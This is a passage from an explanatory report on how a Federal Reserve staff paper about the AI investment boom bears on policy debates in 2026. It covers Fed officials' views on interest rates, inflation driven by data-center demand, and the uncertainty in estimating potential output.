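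The Chinese report, from November 13, contrasts the investment boom with the missing productivity gains and repeats the Board's disclaimer. But it also includes a Morgan Stanley forecast without making clear whether it comes from the paper. The bank expects large cloud companies' capital spending to rise from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027. 金融界 attributes a much lower projection to the paper, an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, or over 2 percent of GDP. That projection covers investment related to US data centers, while the cloud companies also build abroad.

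Other articles from the same weeks discuss similar topics but are not reactions to the paper. Furman's simulation, for example, appeared three days before the paper did.

### The task force and its conference

Kevin Warsh became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026 and soon set up five task forces. One of them assesses the economic impact of AI and other general purpose technologies to inform the Fed's policy judgments (Federal Reserve, *Productivity and Jobs*, 2026). Its leaders are Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic; and Asha Sharma, who runs Microsoft's Xbox business. They know the technology well, but their companies stand to profit from it.

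The task force held a conference at the San Francisco Fed on November 16, four days after the Board published the paper. Saphir and Schneider (2026), in *Fed’s Warsh to take stock of AI revolution*, described the conference as the only public event that the five task forces had scheduled. There is no evidence that the Board chose either date because of the other.

In opening the conference, Warsh said that Board staff had begun using economic models to explore what AI might do. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, quotes the chair's description of the results as "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". Warsh outlined three:

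- **Broad growth.** AI raises productivity, and both workers and owners of capital benefit. GDP growth stays above its long-run average, and the economy remains close to full employment.
- **Growth with job losses.** AI makes the economy more productive, but widespread automation raises unemployment.
- **Disappointment.** After heavy investment and large stock market gains, investors lower their expectations of AI's returns. Share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises.

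The paper can't establish which of these is most likely, because all three could begin with the investment boom it documents. Small effects on total employment are evidence that large-scale job losses have not begun, but weaker hiring of young workers might be an early sign of them.

Michael Barr, a member of the Board of Governors, had presented a similar set of scenarios in February in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026): gradual adoption, a "jobless boom" and a stall in AI's progress. He judged the research so far to be most consistent with gradual adoption. The November paper's finding that most firms use AI lightly or not at all fits that judgment.

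If progress stalls, Barr expects the main danger to shift from jobs to the financial system. He cites the American railroad bankruptcies of the early 1890s and the bond defaults that followed the overbuilding of fiber-optic networks around 2000. One warning sign is that some companies now spread the cost of AI chips over five years or more, instead of the three years that were usual for computer chips. On $30 billion of chips, a five-year schedule lowers the annual expense from $10 billion to $6 billion, which raises reported profit by $4 billion in each of the first three years. If the chips become obsolete after three years, the company must write off the remaining $12 billion.

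### How AI could affect interest rates

The Fed raises interest rates to slow spending when inflation is too high and lowers them when the economy is weak. The right response to AI depends on whether it mainly adds to demand or to supply. Extra demand raises output and prices, so a central bank should resist it, whereas extra supply raises output but lowers prices, so a central bank can let the economy grow without raising rates.

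AI can raise both demand and productivity, but the extra demand comes first. Officials who emphasize future productivity gains see room for lower interest rates, while those who emphasize spending on the AI buildout see a reason to keep rates high or raise them.

But faster productivity growth doesn't necessarily mean lower rates. It makes investment more profitable, so firms want to borrow more, and households that expect higher incomes may save less. Both raise the neutral rate, the interest rate at which monetary policy neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Economists usually state it in real terms, meaning after subtracting inflation:

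Neutral policy rate ≈ real neutral rate + inflation

AI could reduce inflation without making room for rate cuts. In a hypothetical example, if the real neutral rate is 1 percent and inflation is 3 percent, the neutral policy rate is about 4 percent. If AI lowers inflation to 2 percent but raises the real neutral rate to 2 percent, the neutral policy rate is still about 4 percent.

Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, made this argument on November 13, saying that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates over time even if inflation fell. The paper supports the first part of the argument, since firms are already investing heavily and the authors expect lasting productivity gains. It doesn't show that the gains have happened yet, so Jefferson's point applies more to rates in later years than to the Fed's next few rate decisions.

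Barr had reached a similar conclusion on February 17, saying that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates." He had already modestly raised an estimate of the long-run neutral rate because of higher productivity, and he added that data centers could push up prices in the short term if they strained the electricity supply. The paper's evidence on prices strengthens this view. But the paper also finds that the productivity pickup mostly predates generative AI, so a higher neutral rate today would not necessarily be due to AI.

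Barr is also concerned about jobs, and warned on November 12 of "serious short-term disruptions" to the labor market. The paper supports this concern for early-career workers but not yet for the workforce as a whole. If the disruption comes, lower interest rates may not help. Suppose the lowest unemployment rate that the economy can sustain without rising inflation goes from 4 to 5 percent because displaced workers lack the skills for new jobs. If the Fed mistakes this for an ordinary downturn and cuts interest rates to bring unemployment back to 4 percent, the cuts will mostly raise inflation.

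### Warsh and the case for lower rates

Warsh has been the most prominent advocate of the view that an AI productivity boom will let the Fed lower interest rates. The policy rate was between 3.5 and 3.75 percent when President Trump chose him as the next chair at the end of January 2026. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, cites a Financial Times poll in which leading academic economists rejected that view.

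Warsh has since become more cautious. When senators questioned him as a nominee, he acknowledged that the Fed lacked the data to count on AI to ease inflation, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Reserve Nominee Warsh Says AI Is Reshaping the Economy*. In a speech as chair at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on August 28, he asked whether AI would cause a significant and sustained rise in productivity, and if so, when. He also asked how much of the gain would go to AI developers, chip makers and energy producers before it reached other businesses and consumers (Federal Reserve, 2026).

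At the November conference, Warsh said that AI could speed up innovation itself and keep growth well above its long-run average. But his speech covered the risks at greater length than earlier speeches had. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) points out that the speech left out inflation. Data published the week before had shown inflation accelerating in October, and many members of the rate-setting committee had signaled support for further rate increases, including one in December.

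The paper supports Warsh's long-run argument, because its authors think higher productivity could ease inflation. But so far they find higher prices and only small productivity gains, which weakens the case for lower rates now.

Research at the regional Feds also gives little support for early cuts. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* describes AI as a plausible contributor to recent productivity gains but finds no conclusive evidence that the economy has entered a period of high growth. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* reports that new manufacturing capacity is almost entirely in computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, which make up about 3 percent of manufacturing output. Capacity in the rest of manufacturing is still below its pre-pandemic level. The Kansas City paper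 doesn't cover services, where many of AI's gains should appear, but it shows that the boom has done little so far to relieve shortages of most manufactured goods.

Warsh's defenders point to the opposite danger. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth* argues that if the Fed underestimates how much the economy can produce, high rates will discourage the investment that would expand that capacity. The paper can't rule this out, because measured productivity may lag behind actual productivity.

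### Cook, Daly and Goolsbee on inflation

Lisa Cook, another member of the Board of Governors, has become more worried about AI's effect on prices. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, a speech on May 27, Cook (2026) warned that AI investment could add another price shock to those from tariffs and energy. Cook still expected inflation to fall without a rate increase but was prepared to support one if it didn't. Cook also noted that companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion of data center plans but had built only a small portion of them. Cook cited an earlier staff paper for this figure, co-written by Joseph Nichols, who also co-wrote the November paper, so staff research can inform policymakers even when it gets little public attention.

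By September 28, Cook expected AI to reduce inflation modestly within the next few years, but too late to offset the price pressures building in 2026. Irwin (2026), in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*, reports that Cook still opposed using interest rates against price increases confined to chips, computers and software, because higher rates affect the whole economy and these prices should ease as supply catches up. Cook would be more concerned if data centers also drove up the cost of labor, construction and energy for everyone else.

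The paper supports Cook's view of the timing. Evidence on how far the price increases have spread is less clear. According to 金融界, since January 2025 inflation in the core PCE categories most exposed to data centers has been about 5 percentage points higher than in categories with median exposure. This gap suggests that the pressure is concentrated, but it doesn't rule out a wider effect. The gap would be 5 points if AI had added 5 points to inflation in the exposed categories and nothing elsewhere, or if it had added 6 points in the exposed categories and 1 point elsewhere.

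Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, is less confident that the pressure will pass soon. The Fed usually expects price shocks to fade within one to three years, but Daly said on October 6 that relief from this one was probably further away. Brown and Irwin (2026) report in *SF Fed president* that companies in Daly's district have sought contracts to secure future supplies of memory chips, and some are redesigning products to use fewer chips. Daly fears that the shortage will spread to cars and appliances, as chip shortages did after the pandemic.

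The paper's investment projection helps Daly's case, because it implies strong demand for chips until at least the end of 2027. The authors also think some input prices may rise further. But computer prices have recently been rising more slowly, which suggests that the fastest increases may be over.

Daly supported the Fed's rate increase in September 2026 and said further increases would depend on whether the shocks from AI, tariffs and energy faded or reinforced one another. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, sounded more alarmed on November 19. He called inflation "borderline disturbingly high" and said the AI boom was adding to the risk of overheating, according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026).

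Goolsbee argues that heavy business investment is indirectly raising the price of services. The paper supports the general claim that AI has raised inflation, but its price evidence mainly concerns software and the goods that data centers need. Furman's simulation is more relevant to services, and it shows only a modest boost to total demand. AI is therefore probably contributing to the rise in services prices that Goolsbee describes, but is not the main cause.

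### Whether higher rates would slow the boom

Even officials who agree that AI is raising prices can't be sure that higher interest rates will slow AI investment. Daly notes that hyperscalers are not very sensitive to rates, though this could change as they borrow more. In Marketplace's *The AI boom created an inflation problem. What's the Fed to do?* (2026), Randy Kroszner, a former Fed governor, doubts that an extra half percentage point would make much difference to companies so excited about AI.

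For example, a company that borrows $10 billion for a data center pays an extra $50 million a year if its interest rate rises by half a point. If it expects the center to earn $2 billion a year, it will probably build anyway. With the same rise, a family taking out a $400,000 mortgage would pay about $2,000 more a year, which could be enough to make them put off buying a house. Higher rates can therefore reduce inflation while most of the cost falls on people and businesses outside the boom. This is why Cook's distinction between narrow and broad price pressures matters in practice.

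### Why the evidence may come too late

Better data would settle some of these disagreements, but it probably won't arrive in time for the rate decisions of the next few years. *Productivity and Employment*, an August 2026 analysis on the economics commentary site Money and Banking, concludes that the evidence needed to tell different AI futures apart is still years away.

The unemployment rate will do little to help the Fed tell whether AI progress is slow, moderate or rapid. In a survey by Karger and colleagues, economists forecast the economy up to 2030 under each of these scenarios, and their unemployment forecasts differed little. The share of work hours that involve AI, and AI's share of electricity use, should differ much more.

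Even perfect knowledge of AI's technical progress would leave most of the uncertainty about GDP growth in 2030. Disagreement about AI's capabilities explained a tiny fraction of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts, and disagreement about the economic effects of those capabilities explained about 16 percent.

The Fed also relies on quantities it can't observe. One is potential output, the amount the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. A negative output gap, with actual output below potential, suggests the Fed can safely keep rates lower. Money and Banking compares early estimates of the gap with current ones for 111 quarters. The average revision, up or down, was 1.2 percentage points, and in 21 quarters the early estimate had the wrong sign.

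Errors of that size matter. The Taylor rule, a standard guide to interest rates, moves the policy rate by half a point for each point of the output gap:

0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 percentage point

A typical error would therefore change the recommended rate by more than two ordinary quarter-point moves. The errors also last for years. From 2002 to 2014, every early estimate was too pessimistic, by 1.5 points on average. AI could make the errors worse if it changes the economy's underlying growth rate, because the usual methods are slow to detect such a change.

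If AI permanently raises productivity growth, Fed officials may underestimate potential output and raise interest rates unnecessarily. If an AI boom lifts measured productivity only temporarily, they may overestimate potential output and keep rates too low, as officials did in the 1970s when they didn't notice that the economy's underlying growth had slowed.

For now, the analysis recommends moving rates in small steps and paying more attention to changes in the output gap than to its level. For example, if the true gap rises from 1.0 to 1.5 percent while the Fed's estimate rises from −0.5 to 0, the estimated level is 1.5 points too low both times, but the estimated change is right. Past errors in the estimated change were about a tenth as large as errors in the level. This approach also fails if the Fed misjudges how fast potential output is growing, which is the main uncertainty about AI.

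The analysis also recommends that the Fed state in advance which evidence would change its view of AI, report on that evidence regularly, and act quickly when it is clear. Useful measures would include costs in the industries that use AI most and hiring in the most exposed occupations. The most valuable data would link each firm's use of AI to its prices, employment and output, which would require the Census Bureau, BLS and BEA to combine their records. Warsh's task force could ask for this work in its recommendations, due by the end of 2026.
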